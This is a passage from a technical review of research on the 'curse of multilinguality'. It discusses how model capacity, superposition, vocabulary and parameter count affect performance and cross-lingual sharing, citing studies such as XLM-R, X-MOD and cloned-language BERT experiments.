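Even the trained models that maintained their quality did not resemble the construction. In the one successful setup that the researchers could analyse across all its languages, differences between languages took up as much as half of the available dimensions, far more than the theorem requires. In all the setups, the directions that distinguished languages overlapped heavily with those that distinguished concepts, whereas in the construction they are completely separate.

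Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, found that models can fail to use even simple patterns in their data if training is not well tuned. They searched for the smallest transformer that could memorize a set of artificial facts. Some sets had a pattern, such as that siblinghood always runs both ways. A model that uses this pattern has only half as much to store. After an extensive search for good training settings, models needed fewer dimensions to memorize patterned facts than random ones. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier studies had done, models needed as many dimensions for patterned facts as for random ones.

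Basareh and colleagues also found that the number of dimensions needed grew only logarithmically with the number of facts, while the number of parameters grew almost in proportion to it. As the number of random facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the vectors had to grow only from about 3 dimensions to about 19. But each of the 16,640 names in the largest set needed its own vector, and the table of these vectors contained 99% of the model's parameters. When all parameters are counted, the larger models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

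A new language requires more parameters even if it needs no extra dimensions. If a model's vectors have 1,000 dimensions and the language brings 20,000 new tokens, the new rows in the vocabulary table alone add 20 million parameters. The model also needs parameters for the language's grammar and for facts that appear only in that language. The theorem leaves out all of these parameters, and it assumes that all languages express the same concepts with the same relationships. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that real languages may have concepts of their own, which would need additional dimensions.

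### Superposition

Features don't need a dimension each, so separate copies of the concepts for each language could share dimensions. If one copy took 500 dimensions, copies for 100 languages could fit into far fewer than 50,000.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines superposition as representing more features than there are dimensions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. An active feature makes others that overlap with it look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if features are rarely active at the same time.

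*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, illustrates this with two features in a single dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the model stores only the difference between them, h = f₁ − f₂. It reads a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. This fails only when both are active, because they then cancel out. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, both are active on one input in 10,000. If the model instead used the dimension for the first feature alone, it would miss the second on one input in 100.

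Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were always active kept only the two most important. When each feature was inactive 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The arrangement also depended on which features were active together. If two features were never active together, the networks tended to point them in opposite directions, as in the one-dimensional example. If two features were always active together, the networks kept them perpendicular where possible, placed them side by side if there wasn't enough space, and merged them into one if there was even less.

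Most passages of text are in one language, so a feature for "large" in French and another in Chinese would rarely be active together. If a model behaved like these small networks and ran short of dimensions, it would pack the two features into the same dimensions without merging them. It could just as well pack French "large" with Chinese "tax", so features that share dimensions need not share a meaning.

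However, the small networks don't capture the main benefit of merging features. Their task was to recover every feature exactly, so merging two didn't help. A language model uses its features to make predictions, and much of what follows from "large" is the same in French and Chinese. If the model keeps a separate feature for each language, it has to learn those consequences twice.

Those consequences require parameters even when the features themselves take up almost no space. Shi, Li and colleagues report a result by Adler and Shavit on networks that compute yes-or-no features from other such features. The width a layer needs to represent features grows only with the logarithm of their number. But a network of width m can compute at most about m² / log m features, for certain families of tasks and a fixed number of layers. A layer of that width has about m² parameters, so parameters limit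 how many features a network can compute. If a shortage does make models share concepts, it is therefore more likely a shortage of parameters than of dimensions.

But a neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts doesn't prove that a model is short of dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues describe small models in which random starting values gave one neuron several features even though the model had enough dimensions for all of them.

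## What happens to performance as languages are added

If the languages in a model compete for its parameters, performance in each one should fall as developers add more languages without making the model bigger. Researchers first measured this with scores on language tasks, and later with the model's loss.

### The first measurements

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) introduced the phrase "curse of multilinguality" in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. They trained masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, on sets of 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages. Every set included English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu. They tested the models on XNLI, which uses sentence pairs in 15 languages. The task is to classify whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

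Conneau and colleagues found that going from 7 to 15 languages improved accuracy, especially in Swahili and Urdu, which had much less text than English. With more than 15, accuracy fell in all languages. Overall it dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. They explained this as a trade-off between positive transfer and "capacity dilution", in which each language's share of a fixed number of parameters shrinks as languages are added.

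To test this, Conneau and colleagues made the models wider, lengthening their vectors from 768 to 960 dimensions for 30 languages and to 1,152 for 100. The wider 30-language model matched the 7-language one, but the 100-language model still performed worse. They attributed this to its vocabulary. All the models had vocabularies of 150,000 tokens, so each of the 100 languages had few tokens to itself. In another experiment, they enlarged the vocabulary of a 100-language model from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and made the rest of the network narrower to keep the number of parameters constant. Average accuracy rose by 2.8%. Performance therefore depended partly on how the parameters were divided between the vocabulary and the rest of the network, as well as on how many there were.

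The released model, XLM-R, had 550 million parameters, a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens and far more training text. Although trained on 100 languages, it averaged 80.9% accuracy on XNLI and came close to strong English-only models on English tests. So a larger model recovered much of the lost accuracy, as the dilution explanation predicts.

All the models in that experiment trained for the same number of steps, so those with more languages saw less text in each, which could itself have hurt performance. In *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers*, Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) trained models on 13, 30, 60 and 75 languages, first for 125,000 steps each and then with longer training for the larger sets, up to 269,000 steps. In the second series, every model saw the same number of examples in each of the original 13 languages. Ordinary, non-modular models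 still got worse as the number of languages grew, so seeing less text in each language can't fully explain the decline.

### Gains for small languages and losses for large ones

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, trained more than 10,000 small models to measure the effect of adding languages on performance in 252 languages. Each multilingual model had one target language, with between a million and a billion tokens of text. They added text from ten other languages, either the most similar to the target or the least similar. They kept the target language's text and tokenization the same, so adding languages did not reduce its text or vocabulary.

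If a multilingual model reached a certain loss in Finnish, they estimated how much Finnish text a Finnish-only model of the same size would need to match it. For languages with a million tokens, adding 100 million tokens from similar languages helped as much as having 33% more text in the target language, while adding dissimilar languages helped as much as having 22% more. But for languages with a billion tokens, adding another billion from other languages did as much harm as removing 63% of the target text in the largest models and 88% in the smallest.

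Larger models thus suffered less and benefited more. In the smallest models, the gain for languages with little text was worth only 12%. Chang and colleagues conclude that limited capacity probably causes most of the harm. Their models certainly had little capacity, since the largest had about 46 million parameters. Morris and colleagues estimated that a model can memorize 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the largest model could memorize about 165 million bits, or less than a tenth of a bit for each of the two billion tokens in the largest mixtures.

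Chang and colleagues found that, for languages with plenty of text, adding similar languages was slightly more harmful than adding dissimilar ones. The difference was statistically significant in 7 of 12 comparisons. If a shortage of capacity made models share, similar languages should do less harm when the model is full, because they have more in common to share. Chang and colleagues call the result surprising and do not explain it. One possible explanation is that similar languages use the same parameters but need slightly different values for them.

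Machine translation gives a clearer view of what happens as models grow. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, trained models to translate from English into Spanish and other languages. They compared the loss on Spanish with that of a model that translated only into Spanish:

interference score = (bilingual loss − multilingual loss) / bilingual loss

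A negative score means that the other languages hurt performance, and a positive score means that they helped. In one set of experiments, about 15 million English–Spanish sentence pairs made up 20% of the training data. Models with 11 million and 44 million parameters showed severe interference. A model with 176 million showed none, and one with about 700 million translated into Spanish better than its bilingual counterpart.

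Shaham and colleagues also tested whether the number of languages itself affects performance. They divided a fixed amount of other data among 1, 4 or 14 languages. The number of languages made little difference, although having more helped slightly when there was little Spanish data. The "curse of multilinguality" may therefore come mainly from having more to learn. This is how capacity pressure should work, since it depends on the total amount of structure in the data, regardless of how many languages the data covers.

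This interpretation also finds support in a comparison of two models with about 12 parameters per Spanish sentence pair. One had 44 million parameters and 3.8 million pairs, and the other had 176 million parameters and 15.2 million pairs. Performance began to fall at the same ratio of other data to Spanish data in both. In the reverse direction, from many languages into English, only the smallest model performed worse, and only with very large amounts of data. Every language pair then requires writing English, which may leave the model less to learn separately.

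Some measured interference comes from how the training text is sampled rather than from a lack of parameters. Developers usually show a model rare languages more often than those languages occur in the collected text. Shaham and colleagues found that a common setting for this oversampling caused considerable interference in their two larger models, and that a better setting removed much of it. They suggest that poor settings may explain some earlier reports of severe interference.

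### A formula for the cost of adding languages

The most extensive measurements come from Longpre and colleagues, whose study covers 774 training runs and more than 400 training languages. To measure the curse, they varied the number of languages K, the number of parameters and the amount of text, and gave each language an equal share of the text. They then fitted the loss in a single target language with this formula:

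L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D_t^β

This formula extends the one from the first section. L∞ is the unavoidable loss, called E there, and D_t is the number of training tokens in the target language. N, A, B, α and β have the same meaning as before. With one language, K^φ and K^ψ equal 1, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The exponent φ (phi) describes how much the loss due to limited capacity grows with the number of languages, and ψ (psi) does the same for the loss due to limited text.

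Longpre and colleagues found that φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Suppose a developer quadruples the number of languages but keeps the same number of parameters and the same amount of text per language. The capacity term grows by about 16%, because 4^0.11 is about 1.16. This increase is the curse, which the researchers describe as mild. The data term shrinks by about 5%, because 4^−0.04 is about 0.95. This decrease reflects positive transfer, since text in other languages partly substitutes for text in the target language.

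To keep the loss constant, the developer can increase N until the capacity term returns to its old value. If N′ is the new number of parameters, this requires

(4K)^φ / N′^α = K^φ / N^α, so N′ / N = 4^(φ/α) ≈ 1.4

The same reasoning for the data term gives 4^(ψ/β) ≈ 0.68, so each language needs about 32% less text. With four times as many languages, the total text has to grow by a factor of 2.74. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it grows by a factor of about 3.8. Training four separate models of the original size would require four times the computation and four times the parameters in total.

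The formula also gives a rough test of how much the languages share, although Longpre and colleagues don't use it for this. If a model shared nothing and divided its parameters equally among the languages, each language would have N/K parameters and the capacity term would be A × (K/N)^α. Then φ would equal α, and four times as many languages would need four times the parameters. If a new language required no extra capacity, φ would be 0 and the model would not need to grow. The measured factor of 1.4 implies that φ is about a quarter of α, so by this measure the models are much closer to complete sharing than to complete separation.

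But the parameters that languages share need not represent concepts. A mechanism that detects repeated names or tracks open quotation marks is useful in almost any language, and a model could share it across languages without having a common feature for English "large" and French "grand". Such mechanisms could account for some of the saving, and we can't tell from the loss how much.

How much languages help one another also depends on which languages are paired. Longpre and colleagues estimated this for models with two billion parameters, using the transfer score described earlier, where 0 means that a second language makes no difference. The average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same writing system and −0.39 for pairs with different ones, so the typical pair interfered even at this size. English helped most reliably and was among the five best partners for 19 of 30 languages. Help was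 often one-sided, and across all pairs, how much one language helped another did not predict how much it was helped in return.

Longpre and colleagues found that sharing a writing system mattered more than belonging to the same language family, and they infer that languages help each other mainly through the tokens they have in common. Chang and colleagues concluded otherwise, because in their small models grammatical similarity accounted for 24.2% of the variation in performance, and adding vocabulary overlap and geographical distance raised this only to 26.4%. The disagreement matters because transfer through shared tokens could help French and Spanish without the model learning any concept that it also uses for Chinese.

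Model size seems to have little influence on which languages help which. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used models with 50 million and 243 million parameters to estimate how much each of six languages contributed to lowering the loss in each of the others, averaged over different combinations of training languages. The patterns at the two sizes were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.989 excluding each language's effect on itself. However, Cao and colleagues scaled the contributions so that the largest for each language was 1, so the comparison doesn't show whether the larger models had more transfer in total.

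### Vocabulary, practice and parameters

Adding languages can reduce each language's share of the parameters and vocabulary, and the amount of training the model gets in that language. Three studies from 2026 were designed to isolate some of these effects.

Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, avoided the vocabulary problem altogether. Pixel language models read text as an image cut into small patches, so they have no vocabulary to divide among languages. The researchers trained models on 4, 8 and 16 languages and gave each language the same amount of text and the same number of passes through it. They tested English with GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks:

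| Training languages | Parameters (million) | English score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86 | 76.2 |
| 8, with four added in the Latin script | 86 | 75.3 |
| 8, with four added in new scripts | 86 | 75.6 |
| 16 | 86 | 73.3 |
| 16 | 307 | 79.6 |

On all five benchmarks used by Kesen and colleagues, the small model did worse on the four original languages when trained on 16 languages than when trained on 4, and the larger model trained on 16 did better than either small model. An English-only model scored 78.7, but it was trained on four times as much English, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of other languages. Kesen and colleagues trained each model only once, so the small difference between the two 8-language models may be chance. The small model's drop from 4 languages to 16 is less likely to be, and neither a crowded vocabulary nor too little training can explain it.

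This study also measured cross-lingual alignment by testing whether a sentence's vector was closer to the vector of its translation than to that of a sentence with a different meaning. The test used the four languages that all the models shared. In the final layer, alignment was best in the model with 4 languages, weaker in the two with 8 and weakest in the one with 16. If a shortage of capacity increased sharing, alignment should have improved as languages were added.

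The larger model aligned the languages better than the small one in the middle layers, but its alignment declined in the last layers, where the small model overtook it. These results are only moderate evidence against the shortage account because, as in other alignment tests, whole vectors can move apart even if the model keeps all its shared features. The four languages (English, Hindi, Chinese and Ukrainian) also use four different scripts, which matters for a model that starts from the shapes of letters.

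*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, the study of informal spelling mentioned earlier, tests a very small model with 1.49 million parameters. The model's score is 1 if it corrects everything and 0 if it does no better than leaving the text alone. The study treats each of its twelve datasets as a language. The average score over ten of them was highest with two languages, at 0.316, and fell by 40% to 0.191 with all twelve. English did best alone and dropped from 0.384 to 0.088.

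When the study capped the total amount of text, so that twelve languages together had no more than one language alone, the fall was 52%. The study interprets this as evidence that the amount of text doesn't cause the decline. That is right in the sense that adding text didn't prevent the decline, but the cap also left each language with less text, so a steeper fall would be expected anyway. Without the cap, each language kept all its text, but training lasted at most 8,000 steps regardless of the number of languages, so a model with twelve languages was trained less on each. This is one reason the design can't separate the effect of a smaller share of the parameters from the effects of less training or interference, a limitation the study acknowledges.

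The average excludes Spanish and Italian because the model introduced more errors in them than it corrected. Both improved when other languages were added, with the Spanish score rising from −0.847 when trained alone to −0.451 when trained with all twelve languages. These two datasets had the fewest examples of words that needed changing, only about 550 for Spanish. As in the experiments by Chang and colleagues, languages with very few examples to learn from benefited from training with other languages, even in a model that was too small.

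*Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* tests 20 monolingual and 4 multilingual existing models on words with several senses, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". People had rated how closely related the two uses of each word were, and the study measured how well the distances between a model's vectors for those uses predicted the ratings. After allowing for model size, distances from the multilingual models explained 16 percentage points less of the variation in the ratings than distances from the monolingual models.

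The study then looked for properties of the models that could explain this penalty. Multilingual models split words into more tokens, and their vectors pointed in a narrower range of directions. On the Spanish sentences, they also attended less to the word that settles the meaning. Once a statistical model of performance included all three properties, adding whether a language model was multilingual did not improve its predictions. But these are only correlations, and one is puzzling because models that attended more to the decisive word did worse overall.

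Comparing models of the same total size also puts multilingual models at a disadvantage, because they use so many of their parameters for vocabulary. The smaller version of XLM-R has 270 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 250,000 tokens, each with a vector of 768 numbers, which takes up about 192 million parameters. That leaves fewer than 80 million for the layers that compute what a word means in context. An English-only model of the same total size, with a smaller vocabulary, would have many more. The penalty may therefore reflect a shortage of parameters in these layers, which a comparison by total size would not show.

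Of the three studies, the one on pixel models best isolates the effect of model size, but it can't show how extra parameters help. They might give each language more capacity, or they might make it easier to keep the languages from interfering with one another during training.

### Giving each language some parameters of its own

If languages harm each other's performance because they share parameters, another remedy is to give each language some of its own. Pfeiffer and colleagues did this in 2022 with the model X-MOD. In every layer, text passes first through parameters shared by all languages and then through a small module for its own language. The model has 270 million shared parameters, and each language's modules add 7 million.

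For comparison, Pfeiffer and colleagues trained ordinary models with a single module for all languages, so each text passed through the same number of parameters in both designs. As the number of languages rose from 13 to 75, the ordinary models got worse at predicting text, while X-MOD maintained its performance and improved in some languages.

X-MOD may have avoided the curse of multilinguality because it has more parameters or because each language has some of its own. With 75 languages, it has 525 million parameters in its modules and about 795 million in total, while the ordinary model has about 277 million. An ordinary model with 795 million parameters might also have avoided the curse, but Pfeiffer and colleagues didn't include one because each text would have passed through far more parameters than in X-MOD.

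All languages in X-MOD share the vocabulary table, the attention mechanism and the main processing layers, which together contain about 97% of the parameters used to process any one text. To test the model, the researchers trained these shared parts on a task in English and left the modules unchanged. They then replaced the English modules with those for another language, such as Swahili, and gave the model the same task in that language. What the model had learned in English carried over, and X-MOD did better at this than the ordinary models. The shared parts must therefore handle the information needed for the task in a similar way in both languages.

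Pfeiffer and colleagues also added seven languages after training, including German, Turkish and Chinese. For each language, they trained only a new module and new token vectors and froze everything else. The model performed about as well in these languages as in those it had learned from the start. The frozen layers were useful for Turkish even though they had never been trained on it, which fits the idea that they had learned structure common to many languages.

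So private parameters did not stop these languages from sharing. But X-MOD could not have kept a full copy of its knowledge for each language, because a module with 7 million parameters is far too small to replace common parts with 270 million. X-MOD therefore does not show what a model would do with enough capacity for separate copies.

Terra Blevins and colleagues developed this approach further in 2024, when they proposed "cross-lingual expert language models" to break the curse of multilinguality. Private capacity for each language is still the usual remedy, according to the 2026 study of lexical normalization.

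### From competition to sharing

Competition for parameters creates pressure to share concepts across languages, since sharing would reduce that competition, but performance alone doesn't show whether a model shares them. A model with a single set of concepts for all its languages could still get worse as languages are added, because it lacks capacity for their spelling, idioms and local facts. Loss could rise by the same amount in a model that lacks capacity because it stores a separate set of concepts for each language.

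The size of the loss is more informative, and a large loss is evidence against sharing. In the invented example from the previous section, a model with one billion parameters could store 20 languages separately, or 380 if they shared their concepts. If this model began to share as soon as it ran out of space, the 21st language would reduce performance only slightly. A sharp fall when that language was added would mean that the model was still storing much of the common structure more than once. This is only a rough guide, because too little training or poorly chosen settings can also cause a large loss. But a large loss isn't evidence that limited capacity has forced the model to share concepts. Howe and Wingate's artificial languages had all their structure in common, and the extra loss arose because the models failed to share it.

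Positive transfer is a better sign of sharing than interference, and it was strongest in the models with the most capacity. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, languages with little text gained almost three times as much from other languages in the largest models as in the smallest. In experiments by Shaham and colleagues, other languages stopped harming Spanish once the model was large enough, and began to help it only when the model was larger still. If models shared concepts only when capacity was short, these gains should have shrunk as the models grew.

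This evidence is indirect. A larger model learns more from every language, so it could transfer more between languages even if it shared a smaller proportion of its features. Some of the benefit may come from tokens the languages have in common or from general skills such as copying names, neither of which requires shared concepts.

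## Two-language experiments that vary model size

The debate about capacity began with two studies of BERT that compared models of different sizes trained on the same text. K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, found that larger models were somewhat better at applying in one language what they had learned in another. Dufter and Schütze (2020) found that a larger model aligned its languages less well than a small one, and concluded that a multilingual model needs a limited number of parameters to align its languages. Both studies used models that fill in hidden words and have at most 283 million parameters. Later experiments mostly use larger decoder models, which predict the next token and often have a billion parameters or more.

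### Cloned languages

Real languages differ in grammar and subject matter, and either difference could keep a model from sharing concepts between them. They also have some words in common, which could lead a model to share concepts regardless of its capacity. To remove the common vocabulary, K and colleagues created "Fake-English" by adding a large constant to the numerical code of every character in English Wikipedia, which turned each letter into a different symbol. Fake-English has the same grammar, word order and subject matter as English, but no characters in common with any other language in the experiment.

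Dufter and Schütze instead cloned English after tokenization. Their English vocabulary had 2,048 numbered tokens, and they made the clone by adding 2,048 to each number, so token 195 became token 2,243. A model receives only the numbers and starts with an unrelated random vector for each, so it can learn that the two tokens are the same word only from the contexts where they appear.

A cloned language separates the effect of capacity from the effect of vocabulary. The two languages have no words in common, so the model can't use shared words to align them. Differences in structure can't explain a failure to align them either, because the structure is the same. Almost everything the model learns about one language also holds for the other, so a model short of parameters would save as many as possible by sharing. The clone also provides a perfect dictionary for checking the result.

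K and colleagues used the clone, Fake-English, to measure how much a shared vocabulary matters. They trained models on two languages, fine-tuned them (trained them further) on XNLI questions in one language and tested them in the other. Replacing English with Fake-English lowered accuracy in Spanish from 72.3% to 70.9%, in Russian from 66.4% to 65.7% and in Hindi from 60.1% to 59.6%. A model trained on English and Fake-English, then fine-tuned on Fake-English, scored 78.0% in Fake-English and 77.5% in English.

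### A small and a large model on the New Testament

Dufter and Schütze trained their models on an easy-to-read English New Testament (17,178 sentences, about 228,000 words) and its clone. Their small model has 12 layers, like the standard BERT-base, but its vectors have 64 dimensions instead of 768. It has just under a million parameters, compared with 88 million in their version of BERT-base.

A rough calculation suggests that the small model has too little capacity to memorize both copies of the text, while the large model has far more than enough. At 11 bits per token, storing 228,000 words without using any patterns in the text takes at least 2.5 million bits, so storing both copies takes at least 5 million. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter for another kind of model. At that rate, the small model could memorize at most 3.6 million bits and the large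 model about 317 million, roughly 60 times what both copies require.

To measure alignment, Dufter and Schütze used two tests. In word translation, they gave the model each token on its own and checked whether the closest vector in the other language belonged to its counterpart. In sentence retrieval, they did the same with the average vector of a whole sentence. They ran both tests on the vectors that enter the network, called layer 0, and on those at layer 8, where the model has taken context into account. The multilinguality score is the average of the four results:

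μ = (τ₀ + τ₈ + ρ₀ + ρ₈) / 4

Here τ is the proportion of words matched correctly, ρ is the proportion of sentences, and the subscript gives the layer.

| Test | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Word translation, layer 0 | .88 | .63 |
| Word translation, layer 8 | .79 | .47 |
| Sentence retrieval, layer 0 | .16 | .27 |
| Sentence retrieval, layer 8 | .97 | .97 |
| Multilinguality score | .70 | .58 |

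Increasing model size alone lowered the score from .70 to .58, and the whole decline came from word translation. The large model matched sentences as well as the small one at layer 8, and better at layer 0. The word test is also less natural than the sentence test, because it uses single tokens as input to models trained on whole sentences.

Size had a much larger effect once Dufter and Schütze removed other things the languages had in common. BERT adds a vector to each token to mark its position in the sentence, and the third word normally gets the same vector in every language. When the researchers gave each language its own position vectors, the small model's score fell to .30 and the large model's to .01.

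They then made two more changes. First, they gave each language its own special tokens, such as those that mark the start and end of a sentence. Second, they stopped BERT's training from replacing tokens in one language with random tokens from the other. BERT ordinarily has to predict 15% of the tokens, and a tenth of these are replaced by a random token from the whole vocabulary, so about 0.75% of the tokens in an English sentence come from Fake-English. With all three changes, the small model scored .12 and the large one .00. Training the large model for two and a half times as long did not raise its score.

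The two models also aligned the languages at different stages of training. In the small model, alignment rose while predictions were still improving on both the training text and new text from the Old Testament. In the large model, most of the alignment appeared only after the model had begun to overfit, with its predictions still improving on the training text but getting worse on new text. Dufter and Schütze suggest that a model aligns its languages when it has to use its parameters efficiently, and that a small model reaches this point sooner.

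The timing also resembles the race Song and Ye describe between memorizing answers and learning the rule in modular division. If the same thing happened here, having fewer parameters made alignment start earlier by slowing memorization. But this is an analogy, and Dufter and Schütze did not measure memorization separately.

### Are limited parameters necessary?

Dufter and Schütze list four elements as "necessary" for multilinguality: a limited number of parameters, common position vectors, common special tokens and random replacement. Their results don't show that any one of the four is necessary on its own. The large model still scored .58 when it had the other three, so it aligned the languages fairly well without a shortage of parameters. Removing all four together prevented alignment, so a model needs at least one of them.

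The results better support the narrower claim that limited size may be necessary for alignment when little else brings the languages together. When each language had its own position vectors, the small model aligned the languages to some extent and the large one hardly at all. But ordinary multilingual models use the same positions and special tokens for all their languages, so the score of .58 is more relevant to them than the score of .01.

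The two models also differed in learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, as well as size. Dufter and Schütze chose the small model's rate by trying several values, but for the large model they used the standard rate for BERT, which is 20 times lower. A lower rate might leave the vectors closer to their random starting values, where the two languages are unrelated. Without a large model trained at several rates, we can't tell how much of the decline from .70 to .58 is due to the learning rate.

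Overfitting is another difference. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty as the equivalent number of equally likely options. On the training text, the small model had a perplexity of 9 and the large model 2, so the large model had nearly memorized the New Testament. On the Old Testament text, the large model did worse than the small one, at 261 against 217. Developers normally use far more text and try to avoid overfitting, so an overfitted model may provide little evidence about how spare capacity affects a model that generalizes well.

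The main experiment also used a parallel corpus, in which every sentence appears in both languages, although never side by side. When Dufter and Schütze used one half of the text for English and the other half for Fake-English, the small model's score fell from .70 to .25, even with twice as many passes through the text. Increasing the model's size lowered the score much less. They report this test only for the small model, so we don't know how size affects alignment when the two texts differ, as they usually do with real languages.

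Parallel text seems to matter less with more training data. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (Leino and Tiedemann, 2026) compares four decoders with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens of English and Finnish. Translated sentence pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text. All four ended up with about the same alignment, although the pairs may have sped it up early in training and somewhat reduced the number of language-specific neurons. The low score on the divided New Testament may therefore be due to the small amount of training text. But the four decoders were the same size, so this experiment doesn't test the effect of capacity.

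### Better transfer in larger models

K and colleagues varied model size using much more training text, about one gigabyte of Wikipedia per language. They trained models on Fake-English and Russian, fine-tuned them on XNLI in Fake-English only, and tested them in both languages. They measured cross-lingual ability by the gap between the two scores, where a smaller gap means better transfer. The models in this comparison all have 12 layers but differ in layer width.

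The last column below, which is not from the study, shows how much of the accuracy above chance in Fake-English carries over to Russian. Chance is 33.3% because there are three possible answers.

| Parameters (million) | Fake-English (%) | Russian (%) | Gap (points) | Carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.5 | 46.6 | 18.9 | 41% |
| 12 | 71.3 | 56.3 | 15.0 | 60% |
| 30 | 76.6 | 61.4 | 15.2 | 65% |
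| 133 | 79.0 | 65.7 | 13.3 | 71% |
| 283 | 79.6 | 65.4 | 14.2 | 69% |

Going from 4 million to 283 million parameters narrowed the gap from 18.9 to 14.2 points. Most of the improvement came between 4 and 12 million, and K and colleagues conclude that a model needs a minimum number of parameters, beyond which extra ones matter less. In another experiment, they changed only the number of attention heads in the 133-million-parameter model. This had no consistent effect, but the gap varied between 12.2 and 15.5 points, so the small differences among the four larger models in the table could be chance. The 4-million-parameter model is clearly worse.

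With the same amount of text, transfer improved and then levelled off as the number of parameters grew. If sharing required a shortage of parameters, the additional parameters should have weakened it and eventually made transfer worse. Results from a model trained on four real languages also give no sign that fewer parameters help in general. A version with 20 million parameters, 16 layers and three attention heads had about the same gaps between English and Spanish (9.7 points against 9.0) and between English and Russian as a version with 133 million parameters and 12 layers. Only the gap between English and Hindi was clearly smaller, at 23.9 points against 28.3, and the smaller model's extra layers may have helped.

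Depth mattered more than size. K and colleagues built models with 1 to 24 layers and made the deeper ones narrower, which kept the total close to 136 million parameters. The gap shrank from 21.6 points with one layer to 11.3 with 24, so transfer can change greatly with almost no change in the number of parameters. The deeper models had shorter vectors, but a shortage of dimensions probably didn't make them share more, because among models with 12 layers, the one with the shortest vectors had the largest gap. K and colleagues suggest that deeper models are better at extracting meaning and structure, since accuracy in Fake-English generally rose with depth too.

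### The amount of text per parameter

The two studies may disagree because one used about 500 times as much text as the other. The one-gigabyte sample of English Wikipedia that Dufter and Schütze used in a separate experiment contained 8.5 million sentences. If K and colleagues had about as many, we can estimate the number of parameters per English or Fake-English sentence:

| Model | Parameters per sentence |
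|---|---|
| K and colleagues, smallest with 12 layers | 0.5 |
| K and colleagues, largest | 33 |
| Dufter and Schütze, small | 58 |
| Dufter and Schütze, large | 5,100 |

By this estimate, even the largest model in the Wikipedia study had fewer parameters relative to the amount of text it was trained on than the small New Testament model. K and colleagues may never have tested a model with spare capacity, which would explain why transfer did not collapse as their models grew. It would not explain why transfer improved, but that could be because larger models learned both languages better.

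Results from one BERT design trained on different amounts of text fit this explanation. In *What makes multilingual BERT multilingual?*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020) trained the model on 15 languages and tested whether it placed words close to their translations. It did worse than GloVe and Word2Vec, two older and much smaller methods that give each word a single fixed vector, when trained on 200,000 sentences per language, but far better than both with a million. Liu and colleagues suggest that extra capacity may sometimes help cross-lingual ability and sometimes hurt it, depending on the amount of data. But BERT probably also needs more text than they do to learn any language well, so spare capacity may not be the reason it did poorly with less text.

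Other results are harder to explain by the amount of text per parameter. Dufter and Schütze also trained a BERT with 131 million parameters on Wikipedia in English, German and Hindi, which is only about 15 parameters per English sentence. By the estimate above, this model had less capacity for its text than the small New Testament model. After fine-tuning in English, it scored 57% on XNLI in German and 45% in Hindi. With the three changes that had separated the clones, which left the languages with no positions, special tokens or random replacements in common, it scored 37% and 38%, close to chance. A shortage of parameters, if there was one, was therefore not enough to produce much transfer without those shared features.

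Experiments with decoders also suggest that limited capacity does not make models share across languages. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, trained a model with 85 million parameters, not counting its token vectors, on equal amounts of two clones of English. The model hardly aligned them, with an average cosine of only 0.02 between matching tokens. It predicted each clone only as well as a model trained on that clone alone with 89% as much of that clone's text. This figure fell to 73% when the researchers doubled the amount of text and to 64% when they tripled it. If more text per parameter made the model share, each clone should have gained more from the other. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that capacity matters more in longer training when the languages are poorly aligned. If so, the shortage of capacity hurt the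 model without making it share. They found much better alignment when one clone made up 90% of the text. Howe and Wingate's copies of English also stayed largely separate.

The two BERT studies may plausibly disagree because they differ in the amount of text per parameter, but this is untested because neither study varied the amount of text and the size of the model independently.

### Alignment and task transfer

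The two studies also used different measures. Dufter and Schütze tested whether vectors with the same meaning were close together, while K and colleagues tested whether a skill learned in one language worked in another. A larger model might be better at Russian, which would narrow the gap on XNLI even if the model shared no more between languages than a smaller one.

A result from K and colleagues shows that transfer doesn't require the languages to be interchangeable. They took the model trained on Fake-English and Russian and tested it on pairs with one sentence in each language. Its accuracy was 51.1% when the Russian sentence came second and 57.9% when it came first, compared with 65.7% when both were in Russian. If the model represented a sentence's meaning identically in both languages, mixing them should have made little difference. K and colleagues suggest that the model may decide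 partly by matching words or phrases between the two sentences, which is easier within one language.

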